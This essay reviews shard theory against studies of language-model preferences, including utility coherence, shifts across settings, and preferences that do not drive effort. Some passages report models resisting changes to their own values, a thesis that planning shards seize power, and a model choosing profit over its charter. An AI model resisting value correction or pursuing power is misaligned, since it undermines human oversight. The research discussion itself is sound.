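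Pope also changed his mind about whether shards eventually merge into a single consistent goal. He used to think they would make every trade that benefited them all, so the agent would behave like an expected utility maximiser. By 2023 he thought this would take far too much computation, because the agent would have to predict every context it might meet and weight its shards accordingly. According to *Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims*, a forum post that reviews the theory piece by piece, Turner's plan for an AI that values diamonds had included such trades between shards. So if AI systems turned out to have a single consistent set of preferences, that would fit one version of shard theory and count against another.

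### Does one utility function fit a model's choices?

Evidence for consistent preferences came from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%", and asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of them. The models could answer only "A" or "B". The researchers usually asked each question ten times and used both orders of the options. They then fitted a statistical model in which each outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x):

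P(x chosen over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts a difference in utility into a probability. If x's average utility is 1 higher than y's, and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x with probability Φ(1), or about 0.84.

Pope warned in 2023 that one can describe anything, even a rock, as maximising some utility function. That objection has less force here because the formula has only 1,000 adjustable numbers to fit preferences across the 124,750 possible pairs of 500 outcomes. If a model's preference for an outcome depended heavily on the alternative offered, the formula would fit badly.

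Mazeika and colleagues found that a utility function fitted models' preferences better as the models became more capable. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of the triples tested were cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. Random choices would produce 25%. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest estimated utility more than 60% of the time.

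Some of the preferences were disturbing. GPT-4o's choices implied that one life in Japan was worth roughly ten in the United States, which its developers probably did not intend. The rankings changed little when the researchers translated the questions into six other languages, reworded them, relabelled the options or placed them after long software engineering logs.

These results count against an extreme version of shard theory, in which every option activates its own shards and nothing makes the resulting choices consistent. They count less against a moderate version. Every question was about which state of the world an assistant preferred, so the same influences may have been active throughout.

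Mazeika and colleagues also found evidence that a single network can produce different rankings depending on which character it plays. When a model answered as various American politicians, its utilities as Bernie Sanders correlated at 0.98 with its utilities as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, but at only 0.13 with its utilities as Donald Trump. The persona account predicts this. Shard theorists could say that each name activates different shards, but they would need to explain why those shards together produce such a recognisable politician.

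The closest thing in these data to an arbitrary quirk like timidity among sunflowers may be a preference for a letter. When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever option came first. It consistently chose the money when the sum was $10,000 and the car when the sum was $1,000. Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B" on questions where it had no firm preference. Mazeika and colleagues interpret these habits as the models' way of expressing indifference when they have to choose. Explaining the habits by training history would require showing why one model learned "A" and the other "B", which nobody could check without the companies' training data.

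Another of their tests bears on the theory's claim that agents protect their present values. The researchers added outcomes in which the model's own preferences would later reverse. More capable models disliked these outcomes more, especially when the reversal affected a strong preference. Pope had noticed something similar in informal tests of OpenAI's models. He described a button that would make the model hate humans, and argued that pressing it was a good idea because a model that hated humans would approve. The oldest model accepted the argument, a later one refused but didn't identify the flaw, and GPT-4 identified it. But objecting to a change in one's values is different from steering training to prevent it, and most characters in books would also object to such a change.

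### Coherent in one setting, different in the next

A model's preferences can be coherent within each setting without being stable across settings. They are coherent in setting c if some utility function μ_c(x) over outcomes x fits the choices the model makes there. They are stable if the same function fits its choices in every setting.

Suppose a model ranks three outcomes x > y > z when it writes a news article, y > z > x when it writes a school essay, and z > x > y when it writes a forum post. Each ranking is coherent, but pooling them produces a cycle, because x beats y in two of the three settings, y beats z in two, and z beats x in two. Finding no cycles within one setting is therefore weak evidence about whether the model has one ranking or several.

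In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) tested whether models' choices stayed stable when the task changed. They asked five models to compare 15 countries on six traits, from "better vibes" to life expectancy. In the neutral setting, the models got only the question. In the other settings, they answered it as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script. They could write out some reasoning before choosing.

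The researchers made 300 comparisons, one for each pair of settings for each model and trait. The choices differed significantly in 37% of them, whereas chance would produce about 5%. For subjective traits, the average gap in rank between richer and poorer regions changed by 1.9 positions between settings. All five models favoured poorer regions more than usual in the video script, and richer regions more than usual in the neutral setting, the kind earlier studies had used.

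Trhlik and colleagues also measured utilities for 50 outcomes. The broad ranking of different kinds of outcome stayed the same across settings, but the ranking of outcomes within each kind often changed. Exchange rates, such as the number of lives in one region that the model treated as equal to one life in another, shifted by a median factor of 2.47. A shift of that size would turn a rate of ten to one into about four to one or twenty-five to one. Rewording the question or changing the randomness of the model's output had much smaller effects.

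This is good evidence that a chatbot's values depend on context, as Pope had said, but weaker evidence for shards. Trhlik and colleagues suggest that different settings activate different features, which is close to the language of shard theory. But they point out that Reddit's users hold substantially different values from the general population, and that the varied values in pretraining text carry over into what models express. Although they chose settings that don't tell the model to play someone else, a video script needs a speaker, and a model may well infer a different speaker for a script than for a news article.

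Researchers could distinguish between the explanations by keeping the speaker fixed and changing only the format. They could give the model the same description of a woman's history and opinions each time, and have it write a news article, a Reddit post and a video script as her. If the exchange rates still shifted by a factor of 2.47, the shift would be hard to explain by persona, unless people also express different values in different formats. If the shift mostly disappeared, there would be little left for a separate theory of shards to explain.

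In other studies, too, the result depends on what researchers ask a model to do. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) studies the choices models actually make rather than the preferences they state, and again finds that more capable models have stronger and more coherent preferences. It cites another such study that found only moderate coherence. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) compares the principles models say they follow with their choices in detailed scenarios. GPT's reasoning was more sensitive to context, while Gemini's choices varied more in some areas, including moral questions. *AI Revealed Preferences* objects that such scenarios are still hypothetical, so they may reveal only another kind of stated preference.

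Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked six models for amounts instead of choices, such as how much a particular person would pay for a flight, apartment or hotel. If that person would pay $50 to switch from flight A to flight B, and another $30 to switch from B to C, then switching from A to C should be worth roughly $80. The models' judgements were far from consistent in this way, and no single utility function could reproduce them. This shows that a model can fail to give a coherent account of even one person it is trying to represent, but not that the model's own preferences are inconsistent, because the judgements concerned someone else's.

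### Preferences that don't motivate

A preference that a model expresses in a questionnaire may also have no effect on anything else it does. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) first confirmed that seven post-trained models had coherent preferences over religions, animal species, countries and policies. A single ranking for each model and topic predicted 94.4% of held-out choices.

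They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and to translate from Chinese. In each prompt, they told the model that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the work won a competition. The outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking in one version and from the bottom third in the other. Other language models judged which piece of work was better, without seeing the outcomes.

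| Change to the prompt | How often the judges preferred the changed version |
|---|---|
| A preferred outcome instead of a dispreferred one | 51.2% |
| An appeal to make a strong effort | 76.8% |
| "World-class" instead of "skilled" | 61.2% |
| A harmful cause instead of no cause | 40.5% |

The first figure is indistinguishable from chance. The other three show that the models could write better or worse and that the judges could tell the difference. So a ranking that predicts a model's choices very well may not predict at all what the model will work for.

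Shard theory can explain this pattern well. Post-training gives a model plenty of practice in following instructions and refusing to help with harm, but probably very little in writing better essays for the sake of a favourite country. The dispositions that affected writing quality were the ones that training had probably strengthened in similar situations. This explanation uses the reinforcement-history condition, which the extended theory drops. Nobody published it as a prediction, though, and a shard theorist could have explained the opposite result just as easily by positing a broad shard for the favourite country. The persona account can also explain part of the pattern, since calling the writer "world-class" describes a better writer.

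The extended theory most needs testing on base models, but none of this research appears to include any. Mazeika and colleagues list only chat models, Zhou and Ackerman used only post-trained ones, and none of the five models in *LLMs Contain Multitudes* appears to be a base model. The growth of coherence with scale could therefore come from pretraining, from post-training, or from post-training working better on larger models.

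Given only the question, a base model might look less coherent than a chatbot because it has no usual speaker and could answer as a different person each time. If the question appeared in the miser's diary, the model's choices might become as coherent as a chatbot's. Researchers could compare a base model with its post-trained version in both conditions. If the base model were coherent within each character but the characters shared no ranking, the coherence would be a property of the characters. A ranking that all the characters shared, including those who should disagree with it, would be better evidence of a value in the network itself.

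### Judging the theory claim by claim

*Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims* proposes assessing shard theory's claims separately instead of asking whether the whole theory is true. Some of these claims don't mention shards, such as the claim that people learn most of their values during their lives, or that reward shapes an agent without becoming its goal. The author largely accepts these but is less sure about the claims that do involve shards. For agents trained by policy gradients, the author finds the definition of a shard very broad and struggles to derive falsifiable, non-obvious predictions from it. According to the post, Turner thought that calling it a "theory" might have been a mistake.

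The post defines shards as computations that were useful for getting reward in the past. This definition also excludes useless habits that credit assignment happened to strengthen, like the baby's twitches, even though the same process produced them. A trained network would then contain both shards and other learned habits, and the theory doesn't predict how much of the network's behaviour comes from each.

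The table applies this approach to the predictions that matter most for language models.

| Prediction | Needs the reinforcement-history condition? | Does a simpler account predict it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour depends on context | No | Yes, it follows from text prediction | Held |
| No value-like tendency forms before reward | Yes | No, the persona account predicts the opposite | Failed: base models already leaned towards "love" or "freedom" |
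| Descriptions alone don't create dispositions | Yes | No | Failed in several experiments |
| A disposition weakens as situations become less like training | Yes, though the extended theory can substitute text | Partly, since many learners generalise by similarity | Mixed |
| Preferences shift between settings | No | Yes, if each setting implies a different speaker | Held for chatbots, untested for base models |
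| No single ranking covers all of a model's choices | No | Yes, if the model plays several characters | Held across settings, but one ranking often fits within a setting |
| No useful general system pursues one aim everywhere | No | Yes, developers train for varied requests | Held so far |
| A reward learner pursues several stand-ins for reward | Yes | Partly | Held in the maze network |
| The order of training shapes values | No | Partly, since random starting weights also matter | Hardly tested for dispositions |

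Simpler accounts also make the predictions that clearly held for language models. Most of the predictions that distinguish shard theory depend on past reward, and those failed for base models. This doesn't refute the original theory, which mainly described people and other reinforcement learners. But dropping the requirement of past reward removed most of the ways the theory could have been wrong.

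One of the more specific claims in *Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims* might do better. On this claim, each shard is inactive most of the time, and the active ones work largely independently. Each raises the log-probabilities of the actions it favours, and the network adds the contributions together at the end:

logit of action a = Σ_i s_i(context) × b_i(a)

Here s_i is how active shard i is in the context, and b_i(a) is how strongly that shard favours action a. The author neither accepts nor rejects the claim and recommends examining real networks to find out whether it holds. The claim doesn't depend on a history of reward, so researchers could test it in a base model.

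Suppose that in the miser's diary, removing a candidate greed component lowers the log-odds of a refusal by 1, and removing a candidate suspicion component lowers them by 0.5. If the two work independently, removing both should lower the log-odds by 1.5. If suspicion matters only because it makes the greed component more active, removing both should lower them by 1. If the effects of such components often failed to add up, that would favour Millidge's alternative, in which a network is one big circuit. If they did add up, that would be a success for the extended theory, because neither the persona account nor text prediction requires it. Researchers would have to choose the components before measuring their combined effect, because otherwise they could keep searching until they found a pair whose effects added up.

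### Chain-of-thought agents

In March 2026, contributors to a forum thread, *What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?*, discussed how well the theory had held up. Many AI agents now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. The person who started the thread thought this gave people a better, though imperfect, view of how models reason, and asked how LawrenceC's nine theses looked given this new evidence.

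One critic replied that shard theory describes current language models fairly well, since they aren't maximisers and don't treat reward as their goal. But the critic called the theory "dangerously incomplete" as a guide to more advanced AI, because it doesn't rule out future systems that are maximisers and do treat reward as their goal. The critic expected AI systems to develop this way by default as they became more intelligent and more able to reflect on themselves. On this view, the theory suits animals better than it suits adult humans.

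Neither contributor analysed chains of thought, which would be useful evidence because a shard theorist might expect separate considerations to appear and disappear in them as the context changes. They would need to be checked against behaviour, though, because a consideration can appear in the text and have little influence on the decision. In the shipping experiment, the model sometimes quoted the charter word for word in its reasoning before choosing profit.

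The contributor who started the thread had once argued that shard theory wouldn't hold up for long, because a shard that plans would eventually take control of the agent. But one of LawrenceC's nine theses is that such shards will seize power, so the same event could count as a failure or a success of the theory. The contributor remained unsure which.

If one aim were taking over as models became more capable, their exchange rates should vary less between settings, which researchers could measure. The five models that Trhlik and colleagues tested show no sign of this. The smallest, Llama-3.1-8B, changed its country choices significantly in 15 of 60 comparisons, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 33. But five models are too few to establish a trend, and a more capable model may answer more consistently within each setting, which makes real differences between settings easier to detect.
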